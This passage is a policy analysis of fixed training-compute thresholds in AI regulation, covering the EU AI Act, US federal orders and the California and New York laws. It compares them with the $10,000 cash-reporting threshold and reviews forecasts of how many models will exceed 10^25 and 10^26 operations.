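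This right could become more important as the threshold ages. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations may have been among the most advanced in 2023, but each year a new model trained with the same amount of compute will be further behind the leaders, and its developer will have a stronger argument that the presumption is wrong. If many developers succeeded with that argument, rebuttal would no longer be exceptional, and the Commission would have to judge models one by one, which a fixed threshold is supposed to avoid.

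The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It considers factors such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A developer whose model is covered because of its training compute can argue against coverage at the start, but Article 52 gives it no right to a later reassessment, even if the model has become ordinary by then.

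### Who can change 10^25?

In the European Commission's text, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block one, but neither has to vote for it, so changing 10^25 this way is much easier than passing a new law.

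The clause sets no formula, deadline or direction for changing the threshold. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but more efficient hardware can be an argument for raising the threshold, and better algorithms for lowering it. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, even though the word "shall" makes the clause sound like a duty.

The Commission has not yet updated the threshold. In 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to do so. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic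 risk, the other way a model can come under the rules. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

On 29 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act and postpones its rules for high-risk systems. They left the presumption at 10^25, and it appears unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. This is only weak evidence that legislators endorsed the figure, because the Commission already had the power to change it and they may have been content to leave the decision to the Commission. There is no sign that the Commission has adopted or formally proposed a new figure since.

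The Commission can quickly change a number that appears only in its own guidelines. It consulted on a draft in April and May 2025 and published the final version on 18 July. In between, it raised the rough test for a general-purpose model to 10^23 operations. It had decided that several smaller models on its reference list, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

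### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

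Recent enforcement has concerned conduct rather than size. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use.

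An AI developer counts its own operations and avoids four expensive duties if the total is just below 10^25. This is less of a problem under the cash rule, because a bank counts its customer's money and usually gains nothing by getting the total wrong.

### Two federal thresholds that no longer apply

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on their training of the most powerful models, who held the finished models, how those models were protected, and the results of safety tests. The order set two compute thresholds, which the reference site Longterm Wiki gives as 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained on biological data.

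The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Both numbers applied only until it did so, and the department could have raised or lowered them without Congress. But a rule based on a president's order is also easy to abolish, and President Trump revoked this order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it.

The other federal rule was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It was an export control rather than a reporting threshold, and it required companies to get a licence to export a model trained with 10^26 or more operations if they had not published its weights (parameters). The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, before companies had to comply with most of it.

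Federal policy has since taken a different approach. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The text in the Federal Register provides for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as state-led regulation in the absence of federal legislation.

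### California

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. Besides reporting, the bill would have required outside audits from 2028, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Operators of computer clusters would have had to know their customers and be able to shut down a training run. The version analyzed would also have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

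Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. A start-up that passes the compute threshold but has little revenue would therefore have only the basic duties.

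The law requires companies to publish documents on their safety practices, report severe incidents to the authorities and protect whistleblowers, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Only large frontier developers must publish a full safety framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Only the California legislature can change the state's 10^26 threshold. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature can adopt them, change them or ignore them.

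Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers the bill covered. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed this power to answer the bill's opponents and replaced it with the yearly recommendations. In the same round of changes, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and took out foundation models below the compute threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* credits the recommendations with making the definitions adaptable. The recommendations do give the legislature a regular prompt, but they are much weaker than the power the Attorney General would have had.

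In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this may work for California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but objects to copying the clause into federal law. Congress passes far fewer bills, so a federal agency could recommend a better number every year without Congress ever adopting it. That seems right, and the $10,000 cash threshold suggests that even letting an agency change the number itself may not be enough, since the Treasury can change that threshold without Congress and hasn't.

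In the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers write that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. This suggests they expected coverage to widen, but the Department of Technology can recommend a higher threshold as well as a lower one.

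### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act relied heavily on the cost of computing. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A company counted as a large developer once it had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

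The $5 million test would have extended far below the main threshold of 10^26 operations. At the optimistic 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of that threshold.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows California's definition of a covered model. It also replaces the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

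A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The office probably cannot change the 10^26 threshold by itself, because a general power to make rules does not usually allow an agency to rewrite a definition in the statute. It may have some room to decide how developers count their operations.

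Lawmakers in both states bargained hard over costs, revenue and penalties but kept the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 executive order. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it was about 28 times as large in March 2026 as in October 2023. Relative to those runs, the threshold Hochul signed in New York was therefore as strict as one of about 3.5 × 10^24 would have been when Biden signed his order.

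### One form, or years of duties

A CTR is a short form covering one customer's cash transactions on one business day. The total resets the next business day for the customer, who can then go back to making small deposits without anyone filing anything.

A developer cannot undo a training run in the same way. Once a model has used more than 10^25 operations, it stays above the threshold unless the Commission raises the number. The notification is brief, but the testing, risk assessments, incident reports and security measures that follow continue while the model is in use. The American state laws require less than the EU does, but they also create lasting duties to publish and report.

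Covering too much therefore has different costs under the two thresholds. An unnecessary CTR wastes a few dollars, which is a problem because there are millions of them. An unnecessary systemic-risk classification could make a small developer pay for a whole compliance programme, even if only a few dozen models are above the threshold. With so few cases, however, the EU can offer a rebuttal procedure, which would be unworkable for 20 million cash reports.

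None of the amendment powers in these rules is limited to raising or lowering the number. The table adds the cash threshold for comparison.

| Rule | Number | Status in December 2026 | Who may change the number | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in a day | In force since 1972 | Treasury, by regulation | Either |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Commission, by delegated act | Either |
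| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | In use, not binding | Commission, by revising them | Either |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 | Commerce Department, while in force | Either |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Rescinded | Commerce Department, while in force | Either |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in cost | Vetoed 2024 | A state body, from 2027 | Either |
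| California SB 53 | 10^26; $500 million in revenue for extra duties | In force | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Either; findings foresee wider coverage |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; $500 million in revenue for extra duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Probably only the legislature | Either |

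## How fast do fixed compute thresholds take in more models and developers?

When President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations, and only one, OpenAI's GPT-4, had passed 10^25. Most of the public data since then comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and estimates the compute used to train them.

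| Date | Known models above 10^25 | Known models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |

The EU's threshold covered about four models when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Roughly two more models passed it each month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

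There is much less data for 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold of 10^25 still ended in the middle of 2025. If developers kept to the 2024 pace, about 70 models would be above that threshold by December 2026. The only clear addition above 10^26 is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch estimates at about 5 × 10^26. The true number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher than three, since leading developers now publish fewer details of their training.

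### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

When a company reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the training run, Epoch can calculate the training compute fairly directly. For many other language models, it estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

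Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the known compute of some models and using the method to estimate it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a model at 10^26 operations, but it matters a great deal near the EU threshold of 10^25. The method put two models above that threshold when they were below it. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. One of Meta's Llama 3 models used 6.3 × 10^24, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

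Only nine of the 33 models in the mid-2025 list have an estimate that Epoch calls high-precision. Epoch gives no number for eight others, but infers from each model's quality and its developer's hardware that training compute exceeded 10^25. Another six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One of these is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but Epoch assumed that the model used at least as much as its weaker predecessor, which used 10^25.

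The count is also likely to miss some models. Epoch names 22 more that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot rule out. The real total in mid-2025 could therefore have been anywhere from somewhat below 33 to 55, not counting models that companies never announced.

The count of two models above 10^26 is even less certain. Grok-3 is well above that, at 4.6 × 10^26. The other model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch thinks it could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so it can't have been one of the two models that Kumar and Manning reported in April. Epoch has apparently lowered its estimate for another model since then.

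### Twelve developers

The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu had two each, and Saudi Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and NVIDIA had one each. The four models from 2023 came from OpenAI, Google and Inflection. Over about 18 months, the number of models grew eightfold and the number of developers fourfold.

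For some purposes the number of developers matters more than the number of models. A company that has already written a safety framework and hired people to test its models can use them again for the next model, while a new entrant has to start from nothing. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have the systemic-risk duties.

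Twelve developers is still within that range, and EU law may not cover some of them. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are based outside the United States and Europe, and the Act covers their models only if the companies offer them in the EU. Without these four, the list has 28 models from eight developers.

The drafters nevertheless worried about estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years. They asked the European Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption more quickly, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review".

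California's law can cover a developer before it appears on any public list, because the law applies once a company has started a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Such a run might last for months before the public hears of it.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast, step by step

The most detailed forecast is the one that Kumar and Manning published in April 2025. They start with all the compute in the world that goes into AI, both to train models and to run them. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4 times a year, while the historical data suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

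0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They describe this weighting as subjective, and add random variation to the growth rate to reflect the uncertainty.

Next, they assign 40% of the total for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028, to training models that companies will release. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models for customers. Nobody outside the companies knows the real split. Kumar and Manning mention another Epoch model, in which training's share is 90% in 2024.

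The third step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the models in Epoch's database used 1.35 × 10^26 operations, of which the largest, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. Models that used at least a tenth of Gemini's compute accounted for 90% of the total. Those that used between a hundredth and a tenth accounted for nearly 9%, and smaller models for almost nothing. The pattern was similar in each year from 2017 to 2023, so Kumar and Manning assume it will continue. They also assume that the largest run will use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and favour the lower part of that range because they expect more companies to compete to build the largest models.

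Finally, they draw models at random within each size band until the band's compute runs out, and count how many exceed each threshold. A top band with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for example, has room for six models of 2 × 10^25 or three of 4 × 10^25. They repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times, which produces a range as well as a median.

The forecast gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Above 10^26, the median is 81, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The median total above 10^25 rises by more models each year: 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Its annual growth rate falls, however, from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028.

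### A second forecast, from the other end

A month later, Epoch AI published its own projection, which starts from the largest training run instead of the world total. Epoch calculates that run's compute by multiplying hardware investment by performance per dollar and by the length of the run. In the central scenario, the largest model's compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch then places the other models below the largest, based on the spread of model sizes since 2010.

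In Epoch's central scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2030. The count is 61 in a pessimistic scenario, where investment levels off after two years and only a few developers stay near the top, and 528 in an optimistic one with a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Epoch first assumed a $300 billion cluster for the central scenario, but lowered that to $200 billion because the implied training runs would have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

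| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not given |

The two forecasts agree quite well until 2027, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because both use Epoch's database of notable models. If Epoch has missed models or misjudged their compute, both forecasts share the error.

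### Have the forecasts held up?

Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023. Their result for 2024 is more impressive. They estimated that there were 23 AI models above 10^25, and Epoch had found 24, though they had fixed the size of that year's largest training run in advance.

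Epoch tested a simpler version of its method on years it had left out of the data. Using data up to 2022, its estimates of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. An error of five is noticeable when about 20 models crossed 10^25 that year, but it would not change the overall conclusion.

Since publication, the evidence at 10^25 has been consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 models was already within their range for the end of that year, and another six months at two models a month would have brought it to 45, their median. At 10^26, the number of identified models is well short of the ten that Epoch forecast by the start of 2026. Secrecy could explain the whole shortfall, so it is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

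One input, the growth in the world's total compute in use, is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip sales differ from compute in use, but the two should grow at similar rates over time. At 2.5-fold a year, the world total would grow about sixfold in two years, compared with seventeenfold at Kumar and Manning's median of 4.1.

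That suggests their totals for 2027 and 2028 may be too high, though leading developers have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They have room to keep expanding faster, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If these five gained a larger share, that would help sustain growth at the top of the range but leave less compute for smaller developers who might otherwise cross 10^25.

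### Cheaper chips explain about a quarter of the growth

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has improved 1.49 times a year. The periods differ, but the numbers fit together well:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are fairly compared using logarithms. Cheaper computing accounts for ln 1.49 / ln 5, or about 25% of the growth, and higher spending for nearly all the rest. Higher spending alone would have halved the threshold relative to the largest runs about every seven months, while better chips alone would have taken about 21 months to do the same.

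Kumar and Manning's lower growth estimate, for all AI compute worldwide, can be split in the same way. Better chips account for about 42% of the growth, more chips for 25%, and using a larger share of chips for AI accounts for the remaining third. New chips usually cost more than older ones, so the falling cost of compute accounts for less than 42%.

Some of the extra spending has paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to training time, which has been increasing by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

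### What a run of 10^25 costs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-4's training run cost about $41 million. Epoch puts the compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a run of 10^25 would have cost about $20 million in 2023. If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, the same run would cost about $6 million in 2026, a drop by a factor of 3.3.

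Heim and Koessler's estimate, $7 million at an optimistic rental price in 2024, would fall to about $3 million by 2026 at the same rate. A range of $3 million to $6 million therefore seems reasonable for the computing alone, though it may be too low for many developers. Epoch AI still put the cost of a model on GPT-4's scale at tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and the recent gains came mostly from a new generation of NVIDIA chips that not everyone can get. Developers also pay for salaries, data and failed experiments.

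Many companies that could never have trained GPT-4 can afford to spend a few million dollars. Over the same period, the largest runs have become more expensive, and by 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover both a few very rich companies whose models are far above it and a growing number of smaller developers whose models are just above it.

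The forecasts are also most likely to miss the smaller developers. In 2020, Epoch AI knew of two models above 10^23 operations, which was then close to the frontier. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed that threshold, but only 156 met the criteria for Epoch's database of notable models, such as wide use or many citations. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2028 includes only notable models. If it also leaves out half of all models above the threshold, the true number would be over 300.

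The undercount will probably be smaller this time. A model also counts as notable if it cost more than $1 million to train, and a run of 10^25 will probably still cost more than that in 2028. Such a run should also be too expensive for many of the university groups and hobbyists who can afford 10^23. But Epoch can only count models it knows about, and Kumar and Manning treat their medians as closer to a lower bound.

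### Cash and compute compared

Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the largest training runs grow has changed little, from four to five times a year in its 2024 analysis to five times now, with a 90% range of four to six. US consumer prices rose 7.3-fold between 1972 and 2023. The table is calculated from these growth rates. Its last column shows how long growth takes to erode each threshold by the same factor as inflation eroded the $10,000 threshold in those 51 years.

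| Threshold and what it is measured against | Yearly growth | Half-life | Time to fall 7.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, against consumer prices | 1.04 times | 17.8 years | 51 years |
| Compute, against largest runs (low estimate) | 4 times | 6 months | 17 months |
| Compute, against largest runs (central estimate) | 5 times | 5.2 months | 15 months |
| Compute, against largest runs (high estimate) | 6 times | 4.6 months | 13 months |
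| Compute, if growth slows to the pace of chip sales | 2.5 times | 9 months | 26 months |

The largest known models have grown roughly in line with the trend. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known model in December 2023, used five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in training. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about fifty times the threshold. The threshold therefore fell about tenfold relative to the largest known training run in 19 months, more than $10,000 fell relative to prices in half a century.

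Measured by the number of cases, coverage grows roughly 11 times as fast for compute as for cash. Filings of currency transaction reports rose about 2.3% a year from 2002 to 2023, while in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of new models above 10^25 rises about 30% a year between 2025 and 2028. This gap is smaller than the gap between the thresholds themselves. On the central estimate, the compute threshold falls in relative terms about 40 times as fast as the cash threshold.

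The gap is narrower because growth is fastest among companies whose models were already above the threshold. When OpenAI makes its next model five times as large as its last, the EU's rules cover one more model, just as they would if the two were the same size. Inflation, by contrast, raises the dollar value of nearly every cash transaction, including the many just below $10,000.

### If growth slows

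The largest training runs may grow more slowly from now on, partly because they cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If run length stopped increasing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of nearly fivefold.

Companies may also have better uses for their chips than big training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies use large amounts of compute on experiments to find efficient training methods before they commit to a big run. It also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which some observers attribute to a lack of such efficiency improvements.

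A year after its release, Grok 4 was also still the largest known training run in an overview of Epoch AI's findings that includes data from July 2026. The compute used in the largest known run grew by a factor of about 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If no run had exceeded Grok 4 by July 2026, the average since GPT-4 would fall to about 2.6 a year. Developers increasingly keep these figures private, so someone has probably done a larger run without disclosing it, and public data can no longer show whether growth has slowed.

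A fixed threshold would cover more models each year even if investment in the largest training run stopped growing. In Epoch's pessimistic scenario, that investment levels off at $30 billion, yet the number of models above 10^26 still rises from a handful in 2025 to 61 by 2030. Developers already above the threshold keep releasing new models, and others reach it as chips improve.

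## Do cheaper computing and better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold too broad or too narrow?

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As chips get cheaper, the EU's threshold covers more models that are no longer unusual. Better algorithms also let developers match a covered model with fewer operations, so some equally capable models stay below the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so lawmakers first have to decide what the threshold is for.

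### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of capability. The most familiar estimate, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and other researchers compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The data cover only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text, and end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

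Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b how good the algorithms and data are. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of the day, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, better methods therefore divided the compute needed for a given capability by:

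e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is fragile. Each LLaMA generation had only four models, and the result is 4 with k from LLaMA 2 but 20 with k from LLaMA 3.1. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published still higher figures. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives a factor of 60. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60 was an overestimate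 but 3 was too low.

MIRI's figures are higher partly because they include post-training, the fine-tuning and practice that follow pre-training. That is the right choice for a legal threshold, because a capable model below 10^25 is just as capable whichever stage of training made it so. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also tries to include post-training. Its best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and it attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms.

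Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, which is slower than all of these central estimates. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 then takes 5 × 10^25 in 2025, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027. The compute needed falls below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's in 2028, or much sooner at faster rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in 2027 for what took 10^26 in 2024 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
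|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the example) | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 2.7 times (2024 estimate) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.3 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 5 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 20 times (MIRI's expectation, if it lasted) | 1.25 × 10^22 | 9 months |

The bottom rows may be unreliable, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a developer who shrinks a training run also loses part of the efficiency gain. For the largest runs of 2023, the study estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, or roughly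 2.2 times a year. But its experiments stop at 10^18 operations, so that estimate is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems the most reasonable reading of these estimates, but none of them is precise enough to write into a law.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine cheaper chips and better algorithms in one formula. A developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, and those operations give the model its performance p:

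p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Either improvement also lets a given budget buy more performance, so developers who were already ahead get further. Pilz and his co-authors call this the performance effect.

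They illustrate both effects with a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the firm, and eventually the individual. By then the large company can train models that far exceed X. In practice, leading companies also raise their spending and keep some discoveries secret, which widens the gap. The gap closes only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, a task computers had largely solved by the early 2000s.

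Under the formula, a compute threshold can become too broad or too narrow because the law counts operations, which depend on hardware efficiency (f_h) but not on algorithmic efficiency (f_a). Cheaper chips let developers run more operations on a given budget, which pushes more of them over the threshold. Better algorithms make every model more capable, including those just below the threshold, without changing the count.

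In 2024, a firm that spent $5 million on a training run could buy about 7 × 10^24 operations at an optimistic rental price, too few to reach the EU's threshold. If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, the same $5 million will buy about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 2027, enough for the EU to cover the firm. If the compute needed for a given capability also halves each year, the firm's 2027 model will be more capable than one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 125 times as large as in 2024, and the firm's model will look ordinary by comparison. Whether the EU should still cover the firm depends on whether its model should be compared with those of 2024 or with the largest of 2027.

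### Capable models below the threshold

Developers can also stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. New York dropped its separate test for distilled models from the final RAISE Act.

Post-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can match the gain from 5 to 20 times more training compute, while fine-tuning typically uses about 1% of the main run's compute. They doubt that this lets a small model skip several generations, partly because some enhancements work better on large models. Their doubt was reasonable in 2024, but post-training has become more important since. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after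 October 2024 was a reasoning model.

A reasoning model also does more computation each time somebody uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this can improve a model's capabilities after training. Neither the EU nor California counts this computation. Developers already trade training compute against the compute needed to run a model. According to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more in training. Presumably a developer could also do the reverse, using less compute in training and more to run the model.

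Using AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. This rate cannot be compared directly with those in the table because it measures the price of using AI, not the compute needed to train it. But it does mean that heavy use of a model below the threshold gets cheaper every year.

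Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful, which nobody could easily monitor. But if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of computation during use, its users would need big data centres, which governments could monitor.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

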